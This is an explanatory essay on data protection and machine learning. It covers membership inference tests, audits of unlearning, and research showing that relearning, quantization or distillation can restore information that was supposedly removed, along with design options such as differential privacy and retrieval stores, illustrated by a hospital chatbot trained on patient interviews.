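Training on the same data repeatedly makes membership much easier to detect. When Hayes and colleagues trained a model on half as much data but went through it twice, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74. Another model's AUC rose from 0.57 after one pass to 0.80 after ten. The hospital's chatbot is therefore at greater risk than a general-purpose model if the researchers trained it on the thousand interviews several times. The chatbot would also be easier to test, because training reference models on so few interviews takes little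 compute.

A positive result does not mean that someone can extract the text from the model. Among the members that LiRA correctly identified in its top 1,000, even the easiest to extract would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. The hospital therefore can't substitute a membership test for an extraction test, or vice versa.

### Can a positive result prove anything?

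Suppose Anna tests a commercial chatbot on her forum post and gets a high score. The company denies having used the post. To convince a court, she would have to show that a score this high is very unlikely if the company is telling the truth, so she would need to know the test's false positive rate.

Jie Zhang, Debeshee Das, Gautam Kamath and Florian Tramèr argued in 2024 that this is why membership inference cannot prove that a company trained on someone's data. To measure the false positive rate, Anna would need to know how the company's model would score her post if the post had been left out of the training data, but she has only the one model. She could train reference models, but she doesn't know what else the company trained on or how. If she trains them on text from the web, it may include copies of her post. Duan and colleagues found that most of the existing models they tried as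 a reference worked poorly, and combining all of them did not help.

She could instead test the chatbot on other people's posts that the company is known not to have used. But the obvious candidates are posts written after training ended, and using them would repeat the mistake in WikiMIA, since her post might score higher simply because it is older.

The objection doesn't apply if someone arranged a fair comparison before the training. One way is to plant randomly chosen canaries, the invented details mentioned earlier. Anna could make up 1,000 locker codes, draw one by lot, include it in her post and keep the other 999 secret. Once the company releases its model, she ranks all 1,000 by the probability the model gives them. If the company never used her post, the published code has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ranking first. She knows this without knowing anything about the model, because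 she drew the code at random.

This method has limits. Anna must add the code before the company collects her post, and ranking it requires enough information about the chatbot's probabilities. A code that appears only once may leave no detectable trace, so a low rank would not show that the company didn't train on her post. Graßhoff and colleagues also cite studies in which results depended heavily on the design of the canaries and the questions.

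A developer can randomise on a larger scale within a single training run. The hospital could invent 100 phone numbers and toss a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. If an auditor who does not know the results then classifies 65 of the 100 correctly as included or excluded, luck is a poor explanation, because guessing would do that well only about 0.2% of the time.

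The hospital could do the same with real patients by leaving a random tenth of the volunteers out of training. An auditor could use these patients as non-members to estimate the false positive rate, since only chance separates them from the patients the model was trained on. That would make a positive result for Anna much more convincing, though less so if her recording is unlike any of theirs.

*PANORAMIA* (Kazmi, Lautraite and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to audit a model after training. It uses artificially generated records as non-members, so the audit needs only part of the training data and doesn't require changing the model. The generated records may look artificial, so an auditor should check how well a classifier without access to the model can tell them from real training records, as Wang and colleagues did.

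### Testing whole collections

Another reply, from *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024), is that membership inference does work on large language models, but only when multiple documents are tested together. The paper adapts a method called dataset inference, which combines weak signals from many paragraphs into one result for a document or a whole collection.

Averaging scores over many documents can reveal a difference that is too small to be useful for a single document. Suppose members score higher than non-members by a tenth of a standard deviation on average, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.53. If the documents are independent, averaging 1,000 of them reduces the random variation by a factor of about 32. The same difference is then about 3.2 standard deviations of the average, which is hard to put down to chance.

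But averaging amplifies every other systematic difference in the same way. If the comparison documents are slightly newer or better written, averaging over a large collection will make that difference look like proof of training. The tester still needs comparison documents that come from the same source and that the developer certainly didn't use, such as a random selection that a publisher has never released.

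Dataset inference is useful to a newspaper with a large archive, or to an authority that suspects a company of training on a thousand stolen patient files. The authority could use it to show that the company trained on the files as a group, but not whether Anna's file was among those used. It would also be little help to Anna if she had only one forum post.

### Auditing unlearning

Researchers often use membership inference to check whether unlearning has worked. They compare the unlearned model's errors on the data it was meant to forget with its errors on data it was never trained on. If the test can't distinguish the two, they conclude that the model has forgotten the data.

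In *Forgetting by Design*, Guy and Boonthum-Denecke (2026) used membership inference to check whether an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 had unlearned some of its training data. Before unlearning, the test could distinguish the images to be forgotten from new ones with 57.6% accuracy. After they had unlearned 10%, 20% and 40% of the data, the accuracy was 57.0%, 57.3% and 57.8%, so the method had evidently achieved almost nothing. They also point out that the classifier still recognised about 87% of the images it was meant to forget, but this is weaker evidence, because a classifier retrained without those images would recognise most of them too. The study covers only one simple unlearning method, and others may do better.

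A result of 50% would not have shown that the method worked. Suppose the hospital unlearns 1,000 patients' data, and the method works perfectly for 990 patients but not at all for the other ten, who might well be the ones with rare conditions. Even a test that correctly identified all ten would have an average accuracy of only 50.5%, because it would do no better than chance on everyone else.

Jamie Hayes and four colleagues made this criticism in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy* (2024), and proposed testing each record separately with a version of LiRA. To audit an unlearning method for Anna, the hospital would train many models with her recording and then unlearn it from each. It would also train a group of models without her recording. If the two groups give her diagnosis similar probabilities, the method works for her, at least by this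 measure. If the unlearned models give it noticeably lower probabilities than the others do, the audit detects that too, whereas a test that only checks for low errors would miss it. The study found that tests which treat all records alike had made unlearning look more private than it was.

Carlini and colleagues needed six minutes to train one of their smaller image classifiers. If the depression model took as long, training 256 models for the audit would take about a day on one machine. That is feasible, but a hospital that can train 256 models can easily retrain one without Anna's data instead. The audit makes more sense as a way to test a method once, before relying on it for many requests. A developer of large language models could try this on small models, but success there would not guarantee that the method works on a large one.

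### Why the weights cannot prove it

Examining the final weights would not establish whose data was used either, because different training data can produce the same weights. In the earlier example, training on the records 10 and 2 produced a weight of 6. Training on 4 and 8 would also have produced 6, so no one could tell from the weight alone whether the developer used the 10.

Thudi and colleagues showed in 2021 that a dishonest developer could exploit this with real networks. Training moves the weights in small steps, each based on a batch of records. For each step that used Anna's record, the developer can search for a batch without it that would have moved the weights by almost the same amount. The developer can then produce a training log that leads to practically the same weights but doesn't include her record. An auditor who reran the training from that log would find that everything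 matched. The developer could then claim to have unlearned Anna's record without changing the model.

So evidence of unlearning has to come from the training process. Before training, a developer could deposit a digital fingerprint of its dataset and batch order with an authority, so that the authority would notice if the developer later substituted other batches. If data later had to be removed, the authority could watch the retraining or have an independent company run it. These measures would not help with models whose developers kept no reliable records.

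### PANAME and the regulators' tools

Regulators already expect some developers to run such tests. The CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) lists membership inference among the attacks a developer may have to try before it can claim that its model is anonymous. In one example, researchers train a network to recognise household appliances from electricity consumption. If only a few homes in the data have a certain appliance, the network may recognise it with much higher confidence in those homes than in homes outside the data. Someone could use that difference to work out which households' data was used.

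In most cases, the CNIL wants developers to include the results of such attacks in the documentation they must be able to show to authorities. It recommends starting with easy attacks and moving on to harder ones. The guidance does not define which true or false positive rates count as "insignificant", so two developers could report similar results and reach opposite conclusions.

Small organisations would struggle to run these tests because the research is scattered and most of the published code is meant for experiments. In June 2025 the CNIL therefore launched PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models) with three partners. According to the CNIL's *PANAME* (2025), the government's digital expertise centre PEReN is mainly responsible for writing the software, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI contributes its knowledge of attacks, and the research project IPoP provides scientific leadership. The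 CNIL runs the project and handles the legal side. The four bodies gave themselves 18 months to produce a software library, at least partly open source, that would standardise the tests and make them cheaper.

In early 2026 the partners looked for public bodies and companies in the EU to try the library without payment. According to the CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), testing was to begin in April and publication was planned for the autumn. By early December the CNIL did not appear to have announced a release.

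The application form shows how much the tests depend on cooperation. Applicants state whether they can load the model directly or only send it queries, and whether they can provide internal values such as the error on a record. They also state whether they can supply reference models and, if not, why not. Applicants who can't supply reference models may be limited to the weaker tests.

According to an appendix to the call, if a model's confidence on Mr X's record is close to 100%, this is a strong sign that the record was in the training data. Carlini and colleagues' results contradict this, since the simple threshold was right only 48% of the time on the records with the lowest error. The appendix also recommends using reference models for confirmation, and the results suggest that this step is essential.

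Testing a model for Anna's data also raises a question of purpose limitation, because it processes her data for a new purpose. The CNIL says that tests in this trial can count as scientific research, which is presumed compatible with the original purpose. But participants must apply the usual research safeguards and must not base any decision about an individual on the results. The hospital could therefore use the trial to find out how much its chatbot leaks, but it seems it could not cite the result when answering Anna's erasure request. It would have to run a separate test for that, under a different legal justification.

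### Who can carry out an audit

The original developer is in the best position to run the test, because it has the training data, the weights and the training code. It also has the strongest interest in a reassuring result. It can choose a weak attack, report only the attack's average success, or test the patients whose data are least likely to stand out.

A data protection authority can require the developer to hand over information and give access to personal data under Article 58(1) of the GDPR. If the training data still exist, the authority can search them for Anna's name, which is far more reliable than LiRA. Membership inference is useful when the developer has deleted the data or the authority suspects that the files are incomplete. Even then, the authority needs the weights, enough similar data to train reference models, and staff who can train them.

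Companies that receive a finished model are often worse placed. Graßhoff and colleagues describe a supply chain in which one company trains a model, a second adapts it and a third offers it to users, and each typically knows only the companies directly before and after it. A company at the end of this chain may receive Anna's request without having the training data or knowing who has them. Graßhoff and colleagues call later versions of the model "models in the dark", because people like Anna can't see where they came from or who holds them.

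Anna can usually only talk to the chatbot. If it doesn't show the probabilities behind its answers, she can't run LiRA. For open-weight models, the CNIL offers a tool, updated in August 2026, that traces which models derive from which. It could help Anna or an authority find the descendants of a model trained on her data, but they would still have to test each one to find out what it had retained.

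## Does unlearning remove information or only hide it?

Suppose the hospital has unlearned Anna's transcript and its chatbot no longer answers questions about her. Her diagnosis may be gone from the weights, or it may still be there and the chatbot has only become very unlikely to state it. The difference matters for erasure and also in practice, because people who receive a model often train it further or compress it, and either step can bring hidden information back.

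### What would count as removal

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, propose a strict definition. If the true answer to a question had been different, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. In Anna's case, the weights should look the same, apart from the usual randomness of training, as they would if her diagnosis had been anxiety instead of depression. In symbols:

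I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here Y is the true answer, θ is the trained weights and U is the unlearning procedure. I is mutual information, which measures how much one could learn about Y from the weights. The definition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess from general knowledge.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large language model, so researchers use a relearning test instead. They briefly train the unlearned model on the forgotten data, or on something related, and measure how much returns. Quick relearning does not prove that the information was still there, because a good language model can learn a new fact from a few examples. The test therefore needs a control model that was never trained on the data. If the unlearned model relearns no faster than the control, the test has found no sign that any information remained.

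For example, someone might train the unlearned chatbot on ten of Anna's answers and find that it then correctly answers 80% of questions about the rest of her interview. If a chatbot retrained without her transcript scores 75% after the same extra training, her other answers were easy to guess and the unlearning may have worked well. If the retrained chatbot scores only 30%, the unlearned weights must have kept a good deal of information from her interview.

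### Facts that came back

Deeb and Roger built their test around facts that do not help anyone guess each other, such as the years of major events in the 20th century. They unlearned all the facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. The retraining could not teach the model the test facts, so any improvement on those had to come from what the weights still held. They compared the result with the original model after the same retraining:

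recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

The tests covered gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. For facts from the model's main training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as the model still performed well on other tasks. More aggressive unlearning did not help much. When RMU was strong enough to largely destroy the model's other abilities, retraining still brought back most of the years.

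The result was different for invented birthdays, which the model had learned in a short extra round of training. A model never trained on them got at most 31.2% of the multiple-choice questions right after the same retraining, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. Since the original model's accuracy can't exceed 100%, the unlearned models must also have scored below 35%, close to the model that had never learned the birthdays. As far as this test can show, those two methods removed most of the birthdays, but RMU did not, since its recovery rate stayed high.

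Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. If so, benchmarks that teach a model about invented authors just before unlearning them overstate how well unlearning methods work. The hospital, which added the interviews by fine-tuning, would also have an easier time removing them than a company whose model learned Anna's diagnosis from a forum during its main training. However, the evidence for this comes from a single set of invented facts.

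A low recovery rate also does not guarantee removal, because a method might hide each fact differently, so that retraining on some facts would not uncover the others. To see how easily their test could miss hidden information, Deeb and Roger stored birthdays in the first half of a model's layers and then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, although the stored information was untouched. Retraining on other birthdays brought that accuracy back up to 83%, so the test did detect this kind of hiding.

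In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested whether harmless related text could have the same effect. They used gradient ascent to make a model unlearn ten of the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark, then retrained it on text that mentioned only some of each author's books. When prompted for another title by one of these authors, the unlearned model produced a made-up one, "Tensor Law". After retraining, it produced the correct title, "Le Petit Sultan", which was not in the retraining text. The retraining worked more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, but less often after more extensive unlearning.

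They also made a model memorise part of a Harry Potter novel, unlearned the text, and retrained the model on general facts about the main characters. It could then complete some of the novel's sentences word for word again, although the facts contained none of that text. They tested only 15 passages, and the model did not recover some of them.

Unlearned information was easier to recover if it had appeared more often in the training data. In a simple experiment with lists of first names, Hu and colleagues unlearned the pair "Anthony Mark" and then retrained the model on text that contained only "Anthony". The longest retraining brought the pair back in every test if it had appeared seven times in the training data, and in 23% of tests if it had appeared three times. If it had appeared only once, it never came back. A diagnosis that Anna mentioned once may therefore be harder to recover than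 one she mentioned throughout her interview.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that retraining a model on sentences structured like the forgotten ones brought back more than retraining it on sentences about the same topic. A clinic that receives the hospital's unlearned chatbot might, for legitimate reasons, fine-tune it on interviews with the clinic's own patients. Those interviews would have much the same structure as Anna's transcript, so the fine-tuning could bring back some of what the chatbot had unlearned about her.

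### Rounding the weights

Some information returns without any retraining. People often quantise large models, storing each weight with fewer bits, to run them on cheaper hardware. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested six unlearning methods on news articles and Harry Potter books. On average, the methods that protected the model's other abilities left 21% of the knowledge they were meant to remove, and this rose to 83% after the weights were quantised to 4 bits.

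The cause is rounding. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. With 4 bits, the stored values are 25 apart, so a weight of 30 becomes 25. If unlearning has moved that weight to 33, it still becomes 25, and the change is lost. With 8 bits, the values are only about 1.6 apart, so 30 and 33 stay distinct. In the experiments, 8-bit storage brought back very little. Unlearning is particularly vulnerable to rounding because developers keep the changes small to avoid damaging the model.

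The scores for verbatim text from the books show why the control is so useful:

| | Full precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, plus training on the retain set | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, keeping predictions on the retain set stable | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| NPO, plus training on the retain set | 0.4 | 66.0 |
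| NPO, keeping predictions on the retain set stable | 12.4 | 70.9 |

At full precision, two of the unlearned models scored almost the same as the retrained one, so they would have seemed close to perfect from those scores alone. Rounding changed the retrained model's score very little, because that model had no hidden information to recover.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a remedy that makes larger changes, but only to the parts of the model most involved in the forgotten text. Combined with NPO and training on the retain set, it kept the verbatim score at zero even at 4-bit precision, but the model's score on related material it should have kept fell from 57 to 46. A developer could at least repeat its unlearning tests at every precision it expects people to use, which takes little effort.

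### Newer methods and stricter tests

Researchers have since improved the methods tested in the 2024 studies, and later work has looked more closely at the damage unlearning does. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to process 100 removal requests one after another. The model's accuracy fell from 78.9% to 9.1% on the text it was meant to forget and from 65.5% to 6.2% on other text, so it appeared ruined. Brief training on the forgotten text restored accuracy to 80.0% on that text and 65.0% on the other text.

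The return to 80% could partly be ordinary learning, since the model had just been trained on that text. But the model also returned to 65% on the other text, which it had not been retrained on, so most of that ability must have survived in the weights while the model appeared to have lost it. Much larger changes to the weights prevented both recoveries, but they also made the model useless.

The hospital wants to remove Anna's data permanently with little damage to anything else. Xu and colleagues found only one case that seemed to come close. They changed only the most influential weights, which cut accuracy on the forgotten text from 78.9% to 37.8%. Retraining on text the model was supposed to keep raised that accuracy only to 46.9%. Accuracy on other text fell by about ten points. But the retraining included none of the forgotten text, and in their main experiments a tenth of that text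 was enough to restore performance, so their cautious phrase "seemingly irreversible" is about right.

Several methods from 2026 resist relearning better. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models treated with its method, DareU, relearn information about invented authors more slowly than models treated with gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" training, though DareU still falls short of a retrained model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) used Deeb and Roger's test and compared models that had forgotten the same amount before relearning, which is fairer because a method that forgets little leaves little to recover. Its method reduced how much information the models recovered.

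Good scores before relearning remain a poor guide to whether unlearning has removed information. On two forgotten authors from TOFU, the method in *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 out of 1 on a measure that combines forgetting with the quality of the model's other answers. Both it and a competing method, PDU, still did worse when the researchers retrained the models on the forgotten answers.

The relearning test can be too weak. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) includes a model trained only on the retain set as a control. Some unlearned models seemed robust when the researchers retrained them on retained data alone, but produced most of the forgotten content when the retraining also included the forget set. With one common training algorithm, no model produced the forgotten content after retraining, not even the control. This shows that the algorithm was unsuitable for the test, so its results can't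 be used to judge the unlearning. A developer who reported only those results could make any method look safe. An authority should therefore ask for several kinds of relearning test, and for the control's result in each.

### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

Most unlearning methods try to make a model's answers match those of a model that never trained on the data. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that even a near-perfect match does not guarantee that the information is gone. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, and a control on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to give the same outputs as the control in both languages, until the two were almost indistinguishable. When they trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster, because its weights still held much of what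 it had learned about the language.

In a repeat of the experiment, a model that started from random weights relearned Korean about as slowly as the control. This suggests a remedy that uses distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. The developer first unlearns the data in the usual way, then distils the result into a new model with random weights. The new model learns the old one's behaviour without most of the abilities that the old one had kept but no longer showed. In some of the experiments, the distilled models resisted relearning almost as well as models retrained on filtered data.

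Training a fresh model is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random numbers

The constant β sets the size of the random numbers, and α sets the fraction of each weight's old value that is removed. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 0.6 each weight keeps 40% of its old value. More damage improved protection but made the repair take longer. At its strongest, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80% of the computation.

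That saves little for a company that says retraining costs too much. The larger saving is in finding the data. To filter the training data, a developer has to identify everything it wants to leave out, whereas this method needed labels for only 0.01% of the data. That could help a company that can't find every web page about Anna. Developers already often distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and unlearning the data first would add little to the cost.

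The method worked less well on an ordinary pretrained model with 2 billion parameters. It reduced performance on a general knowledge test by nearly 5%, and other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and usefulness. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, since it used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original training data. They studied whole abilities, such as Korean and multiplication, and the results may differ for a single diagnosis. If the diagnosis still appears in the unlearned model's outputs during distillation, the fresh model can learn it.

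### How deletion can point to the person

Removing someone's data can also give that person away. With exact unlearning, the risk comes from comparing the model before and after. In the earlier example, the records 10 and 2 gave a weight of 6, and perfect removal of the first record changed it to 2. Somebody who sees both weights, and knows that the model averages two records, can work out the deleted one:

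2 × 6 − 1 × 2 = 10

The same calculation works for an average of a thousand records. Large networks are much harder to reverse. But Graßhoff and colleagues cite studies in which access to both versions made membership inference more successful, and one in which attackers recovered deleted training data with high confidence. They stress that the problem affects both exact and approximate methods.

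The risk is greatest for models with public weights, because people who downloaded the old version can keep it. Adding noise during training reduces the risk. Handling requests in groups also helps somewhat, though it delays erasure. If 20 people's records are removed from the average at once, the calculation gives only their total.

Approximate methods can leave traces that someone can detect with only the new version of the model. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested eleven of these methods on 20 forgotten authors from TOFU. An outsider compared the model's replies about these authors with its other replies and looked for anything odd. Four methods failed this test and three passed only in part. The other four passed but damaged too much of what the model should have kept. An odd reply about Anna could reveal that she was in a depression study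 and that she asked to be removed from it.

Tiwary and colleagues also want developers to be able to show people that the deletion took place. As evidence, they use the drop in the probability a model gives to the deleted text, compared with the drop for text it was meant to keep. They keep training the model until the drop is large enough. This proves that the model has changed, but not that the information is gone, because merely hiding a fact also lowers its probability.

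They then conceal the traces by having the original model draft each answer and rejecting drafts that are much less likely under the unlearned model. This improved the average scores for forgetting, keeping other knowledge and concealing the deletion. But the hospital would have to keep running the original chatbot, which still contains Anna's data, so the method would filter the chatbot's answers without erasing her data.

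### Deleted text that a model can still produce

Liu and colleagues showed in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) that a model retrained without a text can sometimes complete it word for word. Some of their examples are unsurprising. A model can follow Friday, December 19 and Saturday, December 20 with Sunday, December 21 without having seen the page. It can also continue a list of American presidents with their terms of office, because the same facts appear in many other places.

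*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a repeat of the experiment, in which researchers deleted every exact copy of 1,000 memorised passages from a model's training data. Many of the texts the model had memorised were software licences and other standard wording, which circulate in many slightly different versions, so deleting the exact copies leaves plenty of near-copies behind.

Anna's locker code, by contrast, is random, so a model can't work it out from a pattern. Her diagnosis is in between, because the model may also have learned it from her brother's interview. A completion is therefore weak evidence that unlearning failed, unless a model retrained without the same text can't produce it. So Anna can't prove from one answer that the hospital ignored her request.

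### Removing data and preventing outputs

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that people use "unlearning" for two different aims: removing the influence of particular training data from a model, and stopping the model from producing certain content. They place most unlearning methods for language models, including those that change the weights, under the second aim, because these methods make an output less likely without guaranteeing that the data's influence is gone. The experiments on relearning and rounding support this classification.

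Removing information from the training data does not guarantee that a model cannot output it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a developer who removes a phone number from the data. The retrained model has still learned what phone numbers look like and could produce that one, though this is very unlikely for a full random number. Their health example is more worrying. Suppose a developer retrains a model without one person's data but keeps the data of many similar people. If a user enters that person's address and other details, the model may still produce an accurate statement about her health, based on the other people's data and the user's input.

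Under the EDPB's with-and-without comparison, that inference does not show that the weights still contain Anna's data. Someone in her position could still demand that the chatbot stop giving the answer, but deleting more of her own records would achieve nothing.

The developer must also decide which data to remove. If the hospital deletes only Anna's transcript, her brother's remarks about her remain, but deleting every interview that mentions a sister with depression would lose other patients' data and make the chatbot worse. Unlearning is usually judged against a model retrained without the removed data. Bogen and colleagues point out that this standard depends on the developer's choice, because removing different data produces a different retrained model. For data protection, the removed data should at least include the brother's remarks about Anna.

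Neither removing information nor suppressing outputs can control what people do with the outputs a model still produces. An insurer can misuse an accurate score from a depression model even if unlearning worked perfectly, and Bogen and colleagues doubt that any technical method alone could prevent such misuse. They advise policymakers to accept that even a developer's best efforts to suppress outputs will be imperfect. They also think methods that can't guarantee removal would probably not satisfy a law that requires training data to be removed.

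They also doubt that unlearning will ever deliver full legal compliance. I find this convincing for controlling outputs, because a useful model has to generalise beyond its training data, and no deletion can rule out everything it might infer about Anna. The doubt is less convincing for removing information, since retraining already works and the main obstacle is its cost, which depends largely on decisions the developer makes before training.

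## Can a model be built so that data can be withdrawn or kept to one purpose?

A developer that plans for withdrawal before training has more options than one that waits until Anna's letter arrives. It can keep data out of the model, limit how much any one record can change the weights, put data in parts that it can remove later, or control who uses the finished model and for what. These designs differ in how well they meet Anna's three demands: that the hospital (a) remove her influence from the weights, (b) stop the model from stating things about her, and (c) let nobody use the model for another purpose.

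### Keeping data out

Leaving out everything about Anna before training fully meets (a), because weights can't retain a record that the developer never used. It also meets (b), unless the model can infer the same facts from other people's data. The hospital can leave out her data fairly reliably because it knows which recording and transcript belong to each patient. It could also label each recording with the purposes the patient agreed to, and have the training software load only recordings with the right label. There would then be no recordings to load when training a model for an insurer. But the labels control only training, so they don't stop an insurer from using an existing clinical model, and (c) remains largely unmet.

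Developers that train on web text have to find unwanted material with automatic classifiers. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a filter for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the texts it should, but 56% of what it removes is harmless, and the developer loses more than 8% of its training data. A filter for one person's data, such as Anna's, would face a harder task, since many texts about her won't give her full name. Even if it caught 98% of them and its errors were independent, it would have only a 36% chance (0.98^50) of catching every one of 50 documents about her.

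Filtering resists relearning much better than unlearning does. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia without the biology articles, then fine-tuned it on biology. It needed 85 million tokens to match a model trained on everything. A model that had learned biology and then unlearned it with RMU needed only 13 million. The experiment removed a whole subject, so it provides little evidence about how well a filter would remove one person.

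Opt-outs work the same way, except that people request the filtering themselves. *The Stack*, a public collection of source code, lets programmers keep their code out of future versions. *AdapterSwap* (2024) points out that this does not change models already trained on earlier versions. An opt-out takes full effect only if the developer trains a new model from scratch and withdraws the old one.

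### Limiting each record's influence

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let D be the training data, D′ the same data with one record blanked out, A the training procedure and T any set of possible models. Training is differentially private if, for every such pair and every T,

P(A(D) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ T) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The inequality looks like the one for certified removal, but it compares two ordinary training runs and involves no unlearning. If ε and δ are small, the model is much the same as it would have been without the record, so there is little left to remove.

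Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with a billion parameters that the company trained this way from the start. Each training step works roughly as follows:

1. For every text sequence in the batch, the computer calculates the slope of the error for all the weights, and the combined length of these slopes.
2. If the length exceeds a limit C, it shrinks the slopes until their length is C.
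3. It adds up the slopes from all the sequences, then adds random noise to the total for each weight. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.61 × C.
4. It divides by the batch size and moves the weights as usual.

One sequence can therefore add at most C to the totals across all the weights combined, and the noise in each weight is about that large. A batch contains about 518,000 sequences. The noise hides a phone number that appears in only one of them, but not a grammatical pattern that thousands share, because their contributions add up.

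Over all of its training, VaultGemma has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion. Since e² is about 7.4, someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Google used a certain sequence can become at most 88% sure. Google also prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. It found no exact or near matches, although every earlier Gemma model it tested had produced some.

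The guarantee makes the model less capable. VaultGemma got 52% on a test of easy science questions and 11% on a quiz, compared with 71% and 40% for Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size. Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Gemma 3 also has a newer design, so the noise may not explain the whole gap. The large loss on the quiz is unsurprising, though, because the noise hides obscure public facts as well as private ones.

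### What the guarantee protects

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to a sequence of 1,024 tokens, whereas the GDPR protects people. The software splits long documents into several sequences and packs short ones together. It may also include a document up to seven times, and each repetition counts as a separate sequence under the guarantee. A short post by Anna could appear seven times, which would raise the bound on ε for that post from 2 to 14.

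Suppose Anna has written a lot online and appears in 50 sequences. To compare the model with one trained without her, we have to apply the inequality 50 times, blanking out one more sequence each time. The bounds add up:

50 × 2 = 100

At ε = 100, the model could be e^100 times as likely with her data as without it, a number with 44 digits. But the guarantee fails much earlier, because δ also grows with each sequence. From the thirteenth sequence on, the δ term alone is greater than 1. No probability exceeds 1, so the inequality then holds for any model, including one that reproduces everything she wrote.

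Google can't use the published guarantee to prove that VaultGemma contains nothing about Anna. The guarantee is a worst-case bound, so it doesn't show that the model reveals her data either, and a more direct calculation for groups of sequences might give a lower figure.

A developer could instead limit each person's total contribution if it knew which texts belong to whom. Developers usually don't know this for web text, but the hospital knows which patient gave each interview. It could fine-tune a public language model on the interviews, treating each patient as one record. *VaultGemma* warns that noise during fine-tuning doesn't protect the data behind the original model, so this would protect only the interviews. It would also considerably reduce the model's accuracy. The computer divides the noise by the batch size, so with a batch of a thousand patients, the same noise would end up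 about 500 times as large as in VaultGemma's training.

If the bound per patient is small enough, differential privacy comes close to meeting (a) in advance and makes the model unlikely to output something that only Anna's data revealed. It doesn't help with (c), because it preserves the patterns that many patients share, and the insurer wants those patterns.

### Keeping facts in a store

A developer can also keep sensitive text out of the weights and let the model look it up when needed. Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *SILO Language Models*, trained models on text in the public domain or under permissive licences and put riskier material, such as news and emails, in a separate store. For every position in the stored text, the store holds a numerical summary of the preceding words and the word that came next. To continue a sentence, the system finds the most similar stored passages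 and combines the words that followed them with the model's own prediction:

P = λ × P(weights) + (1 − λ) × P(store)

Suppose the weights give "depression" a probability of 0.02 after "Anna was treated for", the store gives it 0.9 because of her transcript, and λ is 0.5. The combined probability is 0.46. If the hospital deletes the transcript from the store, it can no longer influence the next answer.

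Adding the store closed most of the gap between the weights alone and Pythia, a similar model trained on less restricted data. Min and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On eight kinds of text that were mostly unlike the training data, average perplexity was 19.0 for the weights alone, 12.0 with a store and 11.3 for Pythia. On clinical notes, the store reduced perplexity from 19.0 to 6.6, well below Pythia's 13.1.

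The researchers also tested an opt-out by removing Harry Potter novels from the store. With six of the seven novels in the store, the average perplexity on the remaining one was 12.9. With none of them in the store, it rose to 16.5, close to the 17.4 measured with the weights alone.

The design has drawbacks. Looking up stored text makes the model considerably slower, and the model can copy that text word for word. Permissively licensed text can also contain personal data. Min and colleagues' training data included court decisions, and they did not explicitly filter out personal information.

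In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) use the same text to train a model and fill a database, but try to keep the facts out of the model's weights. Software marks each fact in the training text, for example that Napoleon was born in Ajaccio, and copies it into the database. During training, errors on the word "Ajaccio" don't count, so the model isn't directly trained to memorise it. Instead, it learns to query the database. To make the model forget a fact, the developer deletes the entry. Deleting entries passed the TOFU benchmark's forgetting test without reducing the model's other abilities.

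*Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (Raeesi and Roed, 2026) tested whether a model could still give facts that had been deleted from its database. Across 12,228 deletions, the model gave the deleted answer in only 0.11% of cases when it had no access to the database. With access, it did so in 0.7% of cases on the original database and in up to 13.6% on databases built to make deletion difficult, where other entries led to the same answer. For instance, after the researchers deleted the capital of the United States, an entry on the seat of the US government could still supply "Washington". Similarly, if the hospital deletes Anna's entries but misses one that refers to her as her brother's sister, the chatbot may still find her diagnosis through that entry.

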